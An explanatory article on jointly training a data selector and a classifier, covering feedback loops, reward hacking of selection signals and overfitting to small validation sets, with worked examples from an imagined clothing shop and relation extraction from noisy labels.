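# Training a data selector and a classifier together: feedback loops, reward hacking and overfitting to the validation signal

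## What is trained, and the three ways it can go wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of clothing. It learns to do this from labelled examples. Data selection is the choice of which examples it learns from, or how much each one counts. Engineers can make that choice with a fixed rule, such as dropping duplicates, or train a second model, the selector, to make it. The selector is trained to improve a number called the selection signal, which in most designs depends on how well the classifier is doing. Each model's training then depends on the other, so when both train at the same time, a mistake in either can spread to the other.

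Suppose an online shop has 100,000 photographs of clothes in ten categories. A script labelled each one from the surrounding text, and about a third of the labels are wrong. Staff have checked another 600 photographs by hand. The shop wants a classifier for new photographs, and a selector to decide which of the 100,000 the classifier should learn from. Researchers use a similar real dataset, Clothing-1M, which holds about a million photographs in 14 categories. Its labels also come from the text around pictures on shopping sites, as *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes. *Drainage* (2025) puts the share of wrong labels at about 40%.

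### Why anyone learns the selection

Wrong labels are the most obvious reason to select training data. Modern neural networks can memorise arbitrary labels (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*), so errors in the training data do not simply average out. A classifier that trains long enough on a raincoat labelled "dress" will reproduce that label and become less accurate on similar raincoats.

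The training photographs may also differ in kind from the ones the classifier will be used on. The shop's archive might be studio shots, while its customers send phone snapshots. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) illustrates the aim with a target set of dog pictures. Training pictures of dogs should get a large weight, pictures of other animals a small one because they may still help, and irrelevant pictures none. The mismatch can be large. In one experiment in *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization* (Grangier, Ablin and Hannun, 2023), a language model had 30 million web documents to learn from, but the target was newswire, with only 10,000 sample stories.

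The best selection also depends on how much compute is available to train the model. Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025), in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, trained small networks to fit a straight line with a ripple on it. One training set contained only points where the ripple is zero, and the other covered the whole curve. The simple set gave the lower validation loss when compute was limited, but the full set did better with more compute. The paper also cites several studies in which elaborate selection methods often failed to beat random selection.

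### The problem in symbols

The standard statement is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that the score of an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one:

minimise over φ: L_val(θ*(φ))

where θ*(φ) is the θ that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ(φ) ℓᵢ(θ) / Σᵢ wᵢ(φ)

θ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, and φ for the selector's. The loss ℓᵢ(θ) is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the label of photograph i. The weight wᵢ(φ) is the selector's output for that photograph, and a weight of zero leaves the photograph out. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, only their relative size matters, so shrinking them all by the same factor has no effect. The inner problem is to train the classifier fully on the weighted photographs, which gives θ*(φ). The outer problem is to find the φ that minimizes L_val, the trained classifier's average loss on checked photographs.

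*Deep Bilevel Learning* (Jenni and Favaro, 2018) uses an early form of this to train image classifiers on noisy labels, with one weight per small batch of images. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) poses nearly the same problem for large language models.

The two levels need different data. If the outer problem used the training photographs as well, the selector could do well by favouring whatever the classifier already fits. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same reason for the separation in the related problem of tuning a model's settings. The shop therefore splits its data three ways:

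- The training set is the 100,000 photographs with unreliable labels. The classifier learns from these.
- The validation set is 300 of the checked photographs. The classifier never trains on them, but they determine the selection signal.
- The test set is the other 300. They influence neither model, and the shop uses them only for the final measurement.

An engineer who looks at the test result and then adjusts the selector has turned the test set into a second validation set.

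### Why the two models train together

Nobody solves this problem exactly for a large model. The obvious method is to follow the hypergradient, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the selector's parameters or the example weights. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Less is More* that every change of the weights would require training the classifier to convergence again, and that the exact formula requires inverting the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. For a classifier with ten million parameters, that table has a hundred trillion entries.

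The usual solution is joint training, which alternates small updates to the classifier and the selector without ever restarting the classifier from scratch. Grangier and colleagues explain that the budget allows for solving the inner problem only once. *BLADE* (2026) similarly tracks two language models with small updates and selects data without first training either to convergence.

In joint training, the selector learns which photographs help the half-trained classifier at that moment, even when others would make a better finished classifier. Das and colleagues show this with a model that has a single parameter θ and two training sources, one with loss θ²/2 and one with loss (θ − 1)²/2. The validation loss is θ²/2, identical to the first source's loss, so the first source should get all the weight. If θ starts far to the left, say at −10, both sources push it right, towards the correct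 value of 0. But the second source has a steeper slope, 11 against 10, so a single step on it lowers the validation loss more. A selector that looks one step ahead therefore shifts weight to the second source, and if θ starts far enough away, the weight on the first source goes to zero. Looking further ahead fixes the problem in this example, and the number of steps needs to grow only with the logarithm of the starting distance.

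How the selector learns depends on whether its choices are discrete or continuous. A choice to keep or drop a photograph has no derivative, so *Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* (2023) replaces each choice with a probability of keeping the photograph, which training can adjust smoothly. With a policy gradient, a rule from reinforcement learning also known as REINFORCE, the selector draws several selections at random, a classifier trains on each, and the photographs in the more successful selections become more likely to be chosen next time. This method doesn't require differentiating the validation loss with respect to the selection, but it is noisy and takes a lot of computation. In the direct version that Wan and colleagues describe, each selector update requires training K separate models, which they consider prohibitive even at K = 5.

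If the weights are continuous, the selector can instead follow an approximate hypergradient, which estimates how the validation loss would change if photograph i counted slightly more. In Jenni and Favaro's rule, a batch gets a large weight when a training step on it would also lower the validation loss, and a zero or negative weight when it would not. The hypergradient gives separate information about every example, whereas a policy gradient has only one score for a whole selection. It also takes more computation. According to Du and colleagues, one common approximation that looks a single step ahead needs three backward passes through the model for each update of the weights.

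### Where the selection signal comes from

The formula above assumes a fixed, checked validation set, but many methods get their signal elsewhere. The source of the signal largely determines which failures are possible.

The easiest training signal to obtain for the selector is the classifier's own confidence. The selector keeps photographs on which the classifier's loss is low, assuming that a high loss indicates a wrong label. A variant checks whether two classifiers agree. Both methods work without checked labels, but they have no outside source of correction.

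A small, fixed validation set with clean labels can guide the selector early in training, but the effect wears off. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks and well-separated classes, such a set first drives the weights of wrongly labelled examples to zero and those of correctly labelled ones to one. Once the classifier's loss on the clean set is close to zero, little signal remains, and the weights are no longer guaranteed to filter out wrong labels.

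Hand-checking a validation set becomes laborious when there are many categories, so some methods assemble one automatically, which lets the selector influence it. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues, 2022) takes the training images on which the classifier has a low loss, treats their labels as probably correct, and picks a balanced and informative validation set from them, which it renews as training goes on. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of this family, but acknowledges that the pool of "probably correct" images is not completely clean. A wrong label that gets into the validation set becomes part of the standard the selector uses to judge all the other images.

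The last source is another model's score. For instance, a separate model can learn to distinguish target examples from general ones, and the selector keeps the examples it scores as most like the target. If that model stays frozen, the classifier's mistakes cannot affect it, but it cannot adapt to the classifier. Grangier and colleagues compared such a domain classifier with jointly trained selectors and got mixed results. On image classification, the domain classifier reached 57.5% accuracy after fine-tuning, against 54.9% with no selection and at most 53.9% with the jointly trained selectors. It also did better on translation, but on newswire text it did worse than no selection, and the joint methods did best.

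### Three failures

In a feedback loop, the classifier's errors shape the selection, which then strengthens those errors. Suppose the shop's classifier mistakes raincoats for jackets early in training. A selector that relies on the classifier's confidence keeps raincoats mislabelled "jacket" and drops correctly labelled ones, because the classifier's loss on those is high. In the next round, the classifier trains on even fewer correctly labelled raincoats and becomes more confident in its mistake.

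Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built an artificial loop of this kind with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For a random half of the examples of one class, they replaced the training label with the classifier's current answer if it was wrong, and with the most probable wrong class if it was right. The training loss rose briefly and then fell, as it would in a healthy run. Average final accuracy on clean test images of that class was between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the loop ran. The experiment exaggerates the speed of the damage because it deliberately corrupts labels, including correct ones, but it shows that a falling training loss is not evidence against a loop.

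A small model in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) explains why a loop can go unnoticed at first. A checker accepts or rejects a model's answers, and the accepted ones return as training labels. Let d be the share of errors that the checker can detect and b the share that it cannot. In each round

d_new = (1 − c)d

b_new = b − γ(d − d_new) + αb

The loop corrects a fraction c of the detectable errors. Some of that improvement carries over to the undetectable errors (the γ term), but wrongly accepted answers reinforce those errors (the α term). As d shrinks, the γ term fades while the α term remains. Over the eight rounds in the paper, the reinforcement offset the improvement but did not exceed it, so a short trial would have looked acceptable.

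Reward hacking means raising the selection signal without serving its purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it for reinforcement learning generally as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Suppose the shop rewards its selector for the classifier's average confidence on the photographs it keeps. The selector can then keep only white T-shirts on a white background, so that the classifier becomes nearly 100% confident on those photographs but learns almost nothing about the other nine categories. Even a sensible reward such as validation accuracy can be hacked if the selector's choices determine which photographs enter the validation set, because the selector can then score well without improving the classifier.

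Validation overfitting is improvement on the validation examples that does not carry over to new examples from the same source. If 300 validation photographs include 30 dresses, of which 24 happen to be red, then red dresses in the training set will lower the validation loss more than blue ones do, and the selector will give them more weight, even if every label is correct. This happens because the validation set is small. A classifier that is right on 80% of all photographs will usually score between about 75% and 85% on a random 300, and a selector that makes thousands of adjustments against the same 300 can exploit much of this chance variation. In data-reweighting experiments with 10 to 1,000 validation examples, *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) found that the gap between performance on validation data and on new data shrank roughly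 in inverse proportion to the square root of the validation set's size.

### Telling them apart

The selection signal looks good in all three cases, so the shop needs evidence from outside it, starting with the test set. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than some base policy, which suggests comparing the classifier with the same classifier trained without a selector. If the selector has raised its signal but the classifier does no better on the test set than that baseline, something has gone wrong.

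This only works if the test set does not share the flaw. Zhang, Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier on chest X-rays they had chosen so that every enlarged heart came from one type of X-ray view and every normal heart from another. Its accuracy was 97.9% on a validation set with the same pattern and about 40% on a test set that broke the pattern. This was not validation overfitting, because the classifier would have scored just as well on new examples from the flawed source as it did on the validation set. A test set drawn from that source would therefore not have revealed the problem.

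A poor test result does not reveal the cause. To find it, the shop can audit the selection by having someone look at a few hundred photographs drawn at random from those the selector kept and those it dropped.

| Failure | Accuracy on the test set | What the audit is likely to turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Low in the categories that the classifier confuses | Kept photographs with wrong labels that match the classifier's mistakes; dropped photographs with correct labels |
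| Reward hacking | No better than without a selector, or worse | Mostly correct labels, but a narrow and easy selection with whole categories missing |
| Validation overfitting | Clearly below accuracy on the validation set | Mostly correct labels, but a tilt towards accidental features of the validation photographs |

These are tendencies, and one run can show more than one of them. A more direct check for validation overfitting is to label a fresh batch of photographs from the same source as the validation set and recompute the signal on it. If the signal drops sharply, the selector had overfitted to the validation set.

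An audit of the selector is more exact when the bad examples are known in advance. Du and colleagues mixed school mathematics problems with unsafe examples at a ratio of two to one, so they knew which examples the selector should reject. Under the usual training objective, the selector became worse at separating the two as training went on. The shop could do something similar by deliberately mislabelling a thousand photographs and counting how many the selector keeps. Random labelling errors are probably easier to catch than systematic ones, so if the shop is worried about raincoats, the planted errors should be raincoats labelled "jacket".

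## A sentence selector rewarded by the classifier it trains

*Reinforcement Learning for Relation Classification from Noisy Data* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early sentence selector whose reward came entirely from the confidence of the classifier it was training, without any hand-checked labels. The classifier takes a sentence that mentions two entities, such as a person and a country, and predicts the relation between them.

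### Labels from a knowledge base

Labelling sentences by hand is slow, so the training labels came from distant supervision. A script takes a fact from a knowledge base such as Freebase, finds every sentence that mentions both entities in the fact, and labels those sentences with the fact's relation. If the fact is that Barack Obama was born in the United States, the script labels "Barack Obama is the 44th president of the United States" as BornIn, although that sentence is about his job.

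All the sentences that mention the same pair of entities form a bag and share one label. Earlier methods usually assumed that at least one sentence in a bag states the relation, so they always kept one. Feng and colleagues checked 100 bags from a widely used collection of New York Times sentences and found that 53 contained no such sentence. A method that keeps a sentence from every bag would train on a wrong label in more than half of them, so the researchers wanted a selector that could discard a whole bag.

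The training data contained 522,611 sentences for 281,270 pairs of entities, so each pair's bag had fewer than two sentences on average. The classifier assigned one of 53 labels, including NA for "no relation".

### How the selector chooses and learns

The selector goes through a bag one sentence at a time and decides whether to keep each one. In reinforcement learning, the information available for a decision is called the state. Here it consists of a numerical summary of the current sentence, the average summary of the sentences kept so far, and a description of the two entities learned beforehand from the knowledge base. The policy, which turns a state into a choice, is a logistic function:

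P(keep sentence i) = σ(W · F(sᵢ) + b)

F(sᵢ) is the list of numbers representing the state, W and b are the selector's parameters, and σ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The selector then draws at random with that probability, so it can try different selections from the same bag.

The reward comes only when the bag is finished. If K is the set of kept sentences and r is the bag's label, the reward is

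R = (1/|K|) Σ log p(r | xⱼ), summed over the sentences xⱼ in K

where p(r | xⱼ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label r for sentence xⱼ. The logarithm is 0 when the classifier is certain of the label and falls further below 0 the less probable it finds it.

The selector learns from this reward by REINFORCE:

Θ ← Θ + α R Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Θ stands for W and b together, α is a small step size, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gave to the choice it made for sentence i. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes this choice more likely. Because R is never above zero, every update makes the sampled choices a little less likely. A reward of −2 scales this decrease twenty times as much as a reward of −0.1, so over many draws the better choices become more likely. For a single sentence, the change to W is α · R · (aᵢ − Pᵢ) · F(sᵢ), where aᵢ is 1 for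 "keep" and 0 for "drop", and Pᵢ is the probability of keeping the sentence. Every sentence in the bag gets the same R, so a bad choice in an otherwise good bag receives little penalty until it has been sampled alongside other choices.

Meanwhile, the classifier trains on the kept sentences in the ordinary way, which raises the probability it gives to their labels. Both updates therefore raise this probability, the classifier's by changing the classifier and the selector's by changing which sentences are kept. Feng and colleagues present this agreement between the two objectives as a strength, but neither update depends on whether a sentence states the relation.

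The classifier also influences the selector through the state, which includes sentence summaries from a late layer of the classifier, a convolutional neural network (CNN). If the classifier has learned to treat "president of" and "born in" as nearly the same, its summaries of sentences with those phrases will be similar, and a selector that only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a summary can hardly keep one sentence and drop the other. Changes to the classifier's parameters can also change the selector's choices, even when the selector's own parameters stay the same.

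### What the reward favours

The following analysis uses only the reward formula to work out which selection would score best. Feng and colleagues did not report an experiment on this.

A mean never exceeds its largest member. So among all the ways of keeping something, the best is to keep only the sentence whose label the classifier already finds most probable. Take a bag labelled BornIn with three sentences, A, B and C, for which the classifier gives that label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2:

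| Kept sentences | Reward |
|---|---|
| A | −0.11 |
| A and B | −0.31 |
| B | −0.51 |
| A, B and C | −0.74 |
| B and C | −1.06 |

Adding B to A lowers the reward even if B is a good example of the relation. The selector gets no reward for keeping more sentences or more varied ones.

If A is correct, keeping only A loses some training data. But if A is the sentence about the 44th president, and B and C give Obama's birthplace, the selection with the highest reward keeps only the wrong sentence. After the classifier trains on A, its probability for A might rise from 0.9 to 0.95, which would raise the reward from −0.11 to −0.05. Both models would improve by their own measures, while the two correct sentences would no longer be used in training. This is a feedback loop, and it is also reward hacking, because the selector can raise its reward just by keeping fewer sentences.

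Among non-empty selections, the reward is highest when the selector keeps only the most probable sentence from each bag. CNN+Max, an earlier method that Feng and colleagues used for comparison, already follows this rule, and their selector was meant to improve on it.

A special reward for keeping nothing makes the difference. An empty selection has no mean, so Feng and colleagues assign it the average over all the sentences in the training data. They call this the average likelihood, but it has to be the average log-probability, because an ordinary probability is positive and would beat the reward for any other selection. The average works as a threshold. If it is −0.69 (a probability of 0.5), any selection from a bag whose best sentence has a probability of 0.4 scores at most −0.92, so the selector gets a higher reward by dropping the whole bag.

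The threshold can remove bags that are all noise, as long as the classifier is unsure about every sentence in them. It doesn't help with the mislabelled sentence at 0.9, which still scores far above the threshold. It may also remove good bags. If the classifier grows more confident overall and the average rises to −0.36, a bag whose best sentence has a probability of 0.6 scores higher when the selector drops it, whether or not the sentence is correct. Bags for rare relations are probably the most likely to be dropped this way, because a classifier learns those relations slowly. The training data has only 18,252 facts for its 281,270 pairs of entities, so most pairs carry the label NA. Such a common label is easy to predict, which may well raise the threshold for all the other labels.

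A real selector may not reach the optimum, because it decides on each sentence before seeing the later ones and uses the same few parameters for every bag. In a bag with one sentence, the decision depends only on whether that sentence beats the threshold. The formula shows which selections the reward favors, but only experiments can show how closely a trained selector approaches them.

### What the safeguards can and cannot stop

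Feng and colleagues first train the classifier alone on all the noisy sentences, before training it together with the selector. Without this step, a classifier with random parameters would spread its probability over the 53 labels more or less by chance, and the selector's reward would be meaningless. They call pre-training "quite crucial" but report no results without it.

Pre-training the classifier helps when the labelling errors are scattered. Sentences that really state a birthplace tend to share wording, such as "was born in", while the mislabelled ones cover many subjects. The classifier then learns the shared wording first and gives those sentences higher probabilities. But if thousands of sentences about presidents are wrongly labelled BornIn, the classifier will learn that pattern too, before the selector starts choosing sentences.

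Jia, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *ARNOR*, raised the same objection, that a selector that compares the classifier's prediction with the noisy label can fail when both are wrong. They re-ran the selector with Feng and colleagues' code and tested it on sentences they had labelled by hand. Their main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported relations that are right) with recall (the share of true relations that the classifier finds). The CNN scored 46.0 without the selector and 49.3 with it.

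They then repeated the experiment with cleaner pre-training data. For each relation, they collected the phrases that most often stood between the two entities and relabelled every sentence without such a phrase as "None". A CNN trained on this data scored 54.3 by itself and 57.9 with the selector. The selector thus added between three and four points in both experiments, while the cleaner pre-training data added more than eight.

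The next safeguard is to pre-train the selector while the classifier stays fixed, so that a selector still choosing at random cannot ruin the classifier by throwing out good sentences. However, the fixed classifier still supplies every reward, so the selector learns to prefer the classifier's confident errors. These errors become training data for the classifier as soon as joint training begins.

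During joint training, Feng and colleagues also keep a slow-moving copy of each network, known as a target network. With each update, the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the original:

Θ′ ← 0.001 Θ + 0.999 Θ′

The selector's choices come from the copy, so a few odd bags cannot suddenly change what it keeps. If the original stayed still, the copy would need about 700 updates to close half the distance between them. This lag damps rapid swings between the two models, but it doesn't prevent a steady drift in the wrong direction, because if the original settles on a mistake, the copy eventually does too.

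### What the tests found

For their main test, Feng and colleagues labelled 300 sentences by hand. The classifier trained with the selector got 64% of them right, compared with 60% for the same CNN trained on everything. Its macro F1, which averages the score over relations so that rare ones count as much as common ones, was 0.42 against 0.40. This is weak evidence for the selector, because the difference in accuracy is 12 sentences, and in a sample of 300, chance can move a score of 60% by more than five points in either direction. The classifier trained with the selector beat methods designed for whole bags by more. One that weights each sentence in a bag reached 56%, and CNN+Max reached 34%.

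They also ran a larger test with Freebase as the answer key. Two kinds of classifier, one designed for bags, did clearly better when trained on the selected sentences. But this test only checks whether a predicted fact is in Freebase, not whether the sentence states it. A classifier that predicts BornIn from the sentence about the 44th president is marked correct, because Obama was born in the United States. The test therefore cannot detect the error that distant supervision introduces.

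An audit of the selector's own decisions is more informative. In a random sample of 300 training sentences, the selector kept 64, of which 45 had correct labels, and rejected 236, of which 177 had wrong labels. Feng and colleagues count this as 74% accuracy. However, 196 of the 300 sentences had wrong labels, so a rule that rejected everything would have scored 65%. The selector did raise the share of correct labels from 35% in the sample to 70% among the sentences it kept, but it also rejected 59 of the 104 correctly labeled sentences. The formula would lead us to expect this kind of loss, though any strict filter would lose some good sentences.

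Dropping whole bags also seems to have worked. Of 100 bags that the selector removed completely, 86 contained nothing but noise, well above the 53 in the earlier random sample. One example was a bag of two sentences about Jonathan Littell, a New York-born writer whose French-language novel had caused a stir in France. Both sentences were labeled as stating his nationality, but neither did. The selector dropped both, while CNN+Max kept one.

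Jia and colleagues got a very different result when they audited the selector in their re-run. They checked 529 pairs of entities in 200 training sentences and found that 213 (40.3%) had correct labels. The selector kept 96.3% of the correct pairs, but only 40.6% of everything it kept was correct, so it must have kept about 505 of the 529. With so little removed, the gain of three points in F1 is hard to credit to cleaner data. Their version of the New York Times data had only ten relations, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. But the same design was strict in one study and almost inactive in the other, and the researchers could not have discovered this from the reward alone in either case.

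Feng and colleagues also compared their selector with a greedy rule that takes the sentences with the highest probabilities under the pre-trained classifier. With the same number of sentences, the greedy rule did much worse on the Freebase test. This is consistent with the analysis of the reward, because the greedy rule appears to rank all the sentences together and so can take its sentences from whichever relations are easiest, whereas the selector's reward mostly compares sentences within one bag.

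Selecting easy examples can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the data. Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, trained a language model on the easiest 5% of examples, those on which a smaller model had the lowest loss. On MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 23.0%, which is below chance, compared with 40.9% for a random 5%. On app reviews it was 22.6%, compared with 58.3%. But the easy examples beat the random ones on hate-speech detection, by 77.8% to 72.6%, and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 57.1% to 54.2%.

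The same study includes selectors that learn from the loss on the selected examples, which is close to Feng and colleagues' reward. A small model trains on each candidate selection, and the selector's reward rises as the model's training loss falls. On the app reviews, this reward led to a better final model than one based on validation loss in four of six configurations. A reward based on validation accuracy was the best of the three in four of the six. Jha and colleagues nevertheless recommend validation loss, which they found tracks final performance much better than training loss does and takes far less computation than validation accuracy. Their selector must choose a fixed number of groups of similar examples from a total of 64 or 128, so it cannot shrink its selection to a single example.

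### Adding hand-written rules

Giving the selector information that does not come from the classifier can weaken the loop. *Posterior-regularized REINFORCE for Instance Selection in Distant Supervision* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) does this with 134 hand-written rules. Each rule pairs a word pattern with a label, and a sentence that matches both is very likely to be labelled correctly. Nearly 4% of the training sentences match a rule.

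For these sentences, the method looks for a policy that always chooses "keep" but otherwise stays as close as possible to the selector's own. The formula they arrive at is softer than that. If p is the selector's probability of keeping a matching sentence, the new probability is

p_rule = p / (p + (1 − p)/e)

with e ≈ 2.72. In other words, the rule multiplies the odds of keeping the sentence by e. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.73, and one of 0.2 becomes 0.40. So a selector that has turned firmly against a correct sentence will still drop it more often than not.

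They also changed the reward to the logarithm of a single probability for the whole bag, which their classifier computes from a combined representation of the kept sentences. The reward is no longer an average of separate scores, so adding a second sentence can sometimes raise it, and the argument for keeping only one sentence does not directly apply. But the reward still depends on the probability of the noisy label, as estimated by a classifier trained on noisy labels.

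A classifier trained on the rule-guided selection had better published precision and recall curves than one trained on the selection from plain REINFORCE. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also conclude that the rules make training more efficient, but they publish no training times. The rules can only count in favor of keeping a sentence, so when a confident error such as the one about the 44th president matches no rule, the selector treats it as it would without them.

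### Later selectors without a validation set

Newer selectors also manage without a validation set, but they have moved away from rewarding the probability of the given label. The closest to the 2018 design is a method that corrects labels instead of dropping examples. Heidari, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Learning to Clean*, train a policy that compares each image with its ten most similar neighbours and may replace its label with a weighted average of theirs. The reward is

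R = exp(−D_all − 0.5 · D_corrected)

D_all is the average disagreement between each image's label and its neighbours' labels. D_corrected is the average disagreement between the corrected labels and the labels of the nearest images that the policy left unchanged. In both, disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of label probabilities are identical.

This reward also has a trivial optimum. If every image had the same label, there would be no disagreement and R would reach its maximum of 1. The policy is unlikely to get that far, because it can change a label only when the neighbours favour a different class. It can more easily make labels uniform within a group of similar images. In the clothes shop from the previous section, if most of a group of similar raincoats are labelled "jacket", relabelling the rest as jackets raises the reward.

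Unlike Feng and colleagues, Heidari and colleagues used a separate network to determine which images count as similar when computing the reward. They trained this network on the noisy data in advance and then froze it. When they used the policy's own changing network instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 80.5% to 78.4% with a fifth of the labels wrong, and from 78.5% to 75.2% with two fifths wrong. This is direct evidence that a model under training should not supply the features for its own reward. However, freezing the network does not remove the errors it has already learned.

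With half the labels wrong on CIFAR-10, the method reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for the best earlier method and 39.4% for ordinary training. On Food-101N, a set of web photographs in which about a fifth of the labels are wrong, it reached 89.2% against 87.3%. The artificial errors on CIFAR depended on what each image looked like, which made them harder to correct than random ones, but neighbours' labels still seem to have been right often enough for the method to work.

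*RL-Selector* and *Data Agent* have a different aim, which is to save computation by leaving out images that teach the classifier little. Both reward the selector for choosing examples that stand out, so they are prone to the opposite mistake. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Selector*, reward it for keeping images that are far from others with the same label:

r = |share kept − target share| / c + wᵢ · Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

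Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j of the same class, computed from a neural network's features, and wᵢ is the selector's score for image i. The constant c only scales the first term to between 0 and 1. As printed, that term grows as the selection gets further from its target size, so it should have a minus sign. The method separately keeps the final share within 1% of the target.

The fixed target size prevents the selector from choosing only one image, and the reward does not include the probability of the label. The network that measures the distances also trains on all the data, regardless of what the selector picks, so the selector cannot corrupt its own reward. But it can still collect wrong labels. A raincoat labelled "dress", for example, is far from the real dresses, so the selector gets a high reward for keeping it. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled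 images tend to be outliers and that the method may not be useful when they dominate.

The tests used standard datasets without added label errors. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on the selected 20% of the images reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for a random 20%. With 90% of the images, it reached 96.4%, slightly more than the 96.1% for the full set. Reinforcement learning helped modestly. On CIFAR-100, with 70% of the images kept, accuracy was 76.6% with the trained selector and 75.0% with a single ranking by distance.

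Yang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agent*, go further and reverse the sign of the 2018 reward:

R = v · loss + (1 − v) · entropy

The loss is −log p for the given label, so it is high exactly where Feng and colleagues' reward is low. For the three sentences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the loss would be 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61, so the selector would favour the last. The entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. The weight v changes automatically during training and gives more influence to whichever of the two signals varies more between examples.

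Here the classifier does train on what the selector picks, so the two models form a loop. The loop partly corrects itself, because once the classifier has learned an example, the loss on it falls and the selector picks others. Wrong labels are an exception, because a classifier that recognises raincoats will have a high loss on the raincoat labelled "dress" until it has memorised the error, and until then the selector is rewarded for choosing it. The method also uses PPO, a form of policy gradient that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Like the target networks of 2018, PPO makes joint training steadier without changing what is rewarded.

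*Data Agent* reached 76.8% accuracy in 85 GPU hours with 60% of the images in ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes. Training on all the images gave 76.4% in 140 GPU hours. On CIFAR-100, *Data Agent* reached 78.9% with half the data, compared with 78.2% for the full set and 75.3% for a fresh random half in every pass.

It also did well on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, when a fifth of the labels were wrong. With 30% of the data, accuracy was 41.9%, against 36.1% for random selection. For this test, however, Yang, Su and colleagues added an outside signal that measures whether each picture matches the text of its label. They report no result on noisy labels without this signal, so it may account for most of the gain.

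## Classifiers that choose their own training examples by low loss

Feng and colleagues trained a separate selector and rewarded it with the classifier's confidence. A simpler design replaces the trained selector with a fixed rule that keeps the examples on which the classifier's loss is lowest. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes this rule as widely adopted. In most versions, the rule keeps a set share of the data, so the selection cannot shrink to a single example, an outcome the likelihood reward encouraged. In the best-known version, *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), two classifiers train side by side and choose examples for each other.

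### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels, but they usually learn simple patterns shared by many examples first (*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, 2017). Thousands of correctly labelled images of raincoats push the network's parameters in similar directions, so the loss on them falls quickly. If the wrong labels are random, their effects on the parameters mostly cancel out, and the network has to fit each one separately. Theory predicts similar behaviour in deep linear networks, a simplified kind that is easier to analyse. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), they learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first and fit noise late in training.

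For a while, then, a high loss is evidence of a wrong label. Self-paced learning turns this into a rule. In the notation of the first section, with a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example, it chooses the classifier and the weights together to minimise

Σ vᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − λ Σ vᵢ

Example i, with weight vᵢ and loss ℓᵢ, adds vᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ) to the objective, so its best weight is 1 if its loss is below the cutoff λ and 0 if it is above. With these weights, the classifier minimises Σ min(ℓᵢ, λ), apart from a constant. An example with a loss above λ adds λ to this sum however large its loss is, so it has no effect on the parameter updates. *MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) derives this for a smoother version of the rule and explains that it stops wrong labels from dominating the training.

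The flat part of the objective also creates a feedback loop. When a label contradicts the classifier's prediction strongly enough, the rule drops the example, even though training on it could have changed the prediction. A single network that selects by its own loss therefore keeps the examples it already predicts well, whether or not their labels are correct.

### How the rule loses rare examples

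Suppose the clothes shop has 1,000 photographs labelled "raincoat". Of these, 800 show ordinary raincoats, 100 show transparent plastic ones, and 100 show something else. The rule keeps the 800 with the lowest loss. The losses below are invented, but they show what tends to happen:

| Photographs | Early loss | Kept? | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 common, correct label | 0.3 | Yes | 0.1 |
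| 100 rare, correct label | 1.8 | No | 1.9 |
| 100 wrong label | 2.2 | No | 2.9 |

The rule drops the transparent raincoats along with the mislabelled photographs. The classifier then trains only on ordinary raincoats, so its loss on the transparent ones stays high and the rule drops them again. The usual measures still look excellent, because every kept label is correct and the selection includes 89% of the correctly labelled photographs. If the classifier recognises every ordinary raincoat and no transparent one, it still finds 89% of the raincoats in a test set with the same mix. Someone would have to measure accuracy on transparent raincoats separately to see the failure.

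The photographs of transparent raincoats can return to the training set without intervention if training on ordinary raincoats lowers their loss, for instance because both kinds have hoods. Keeping 900 photographs would also bring them back in this example, but if their loss were higher than that of the mislabelled photographs, the larger quota would add the mislabelled ones instead. The shop could also add back a random tenth of the dropped photographs in each round, including about ten transparent raincoats and ten wrong labels. The transparent raincoats share a pattern, so their loss should fall sooner than that of scattered errors. The shop could also have staff check some of the dropped labels, or reserve a quota for transparent raincoats, though a reserved quota requires knowing about the group beforehand.

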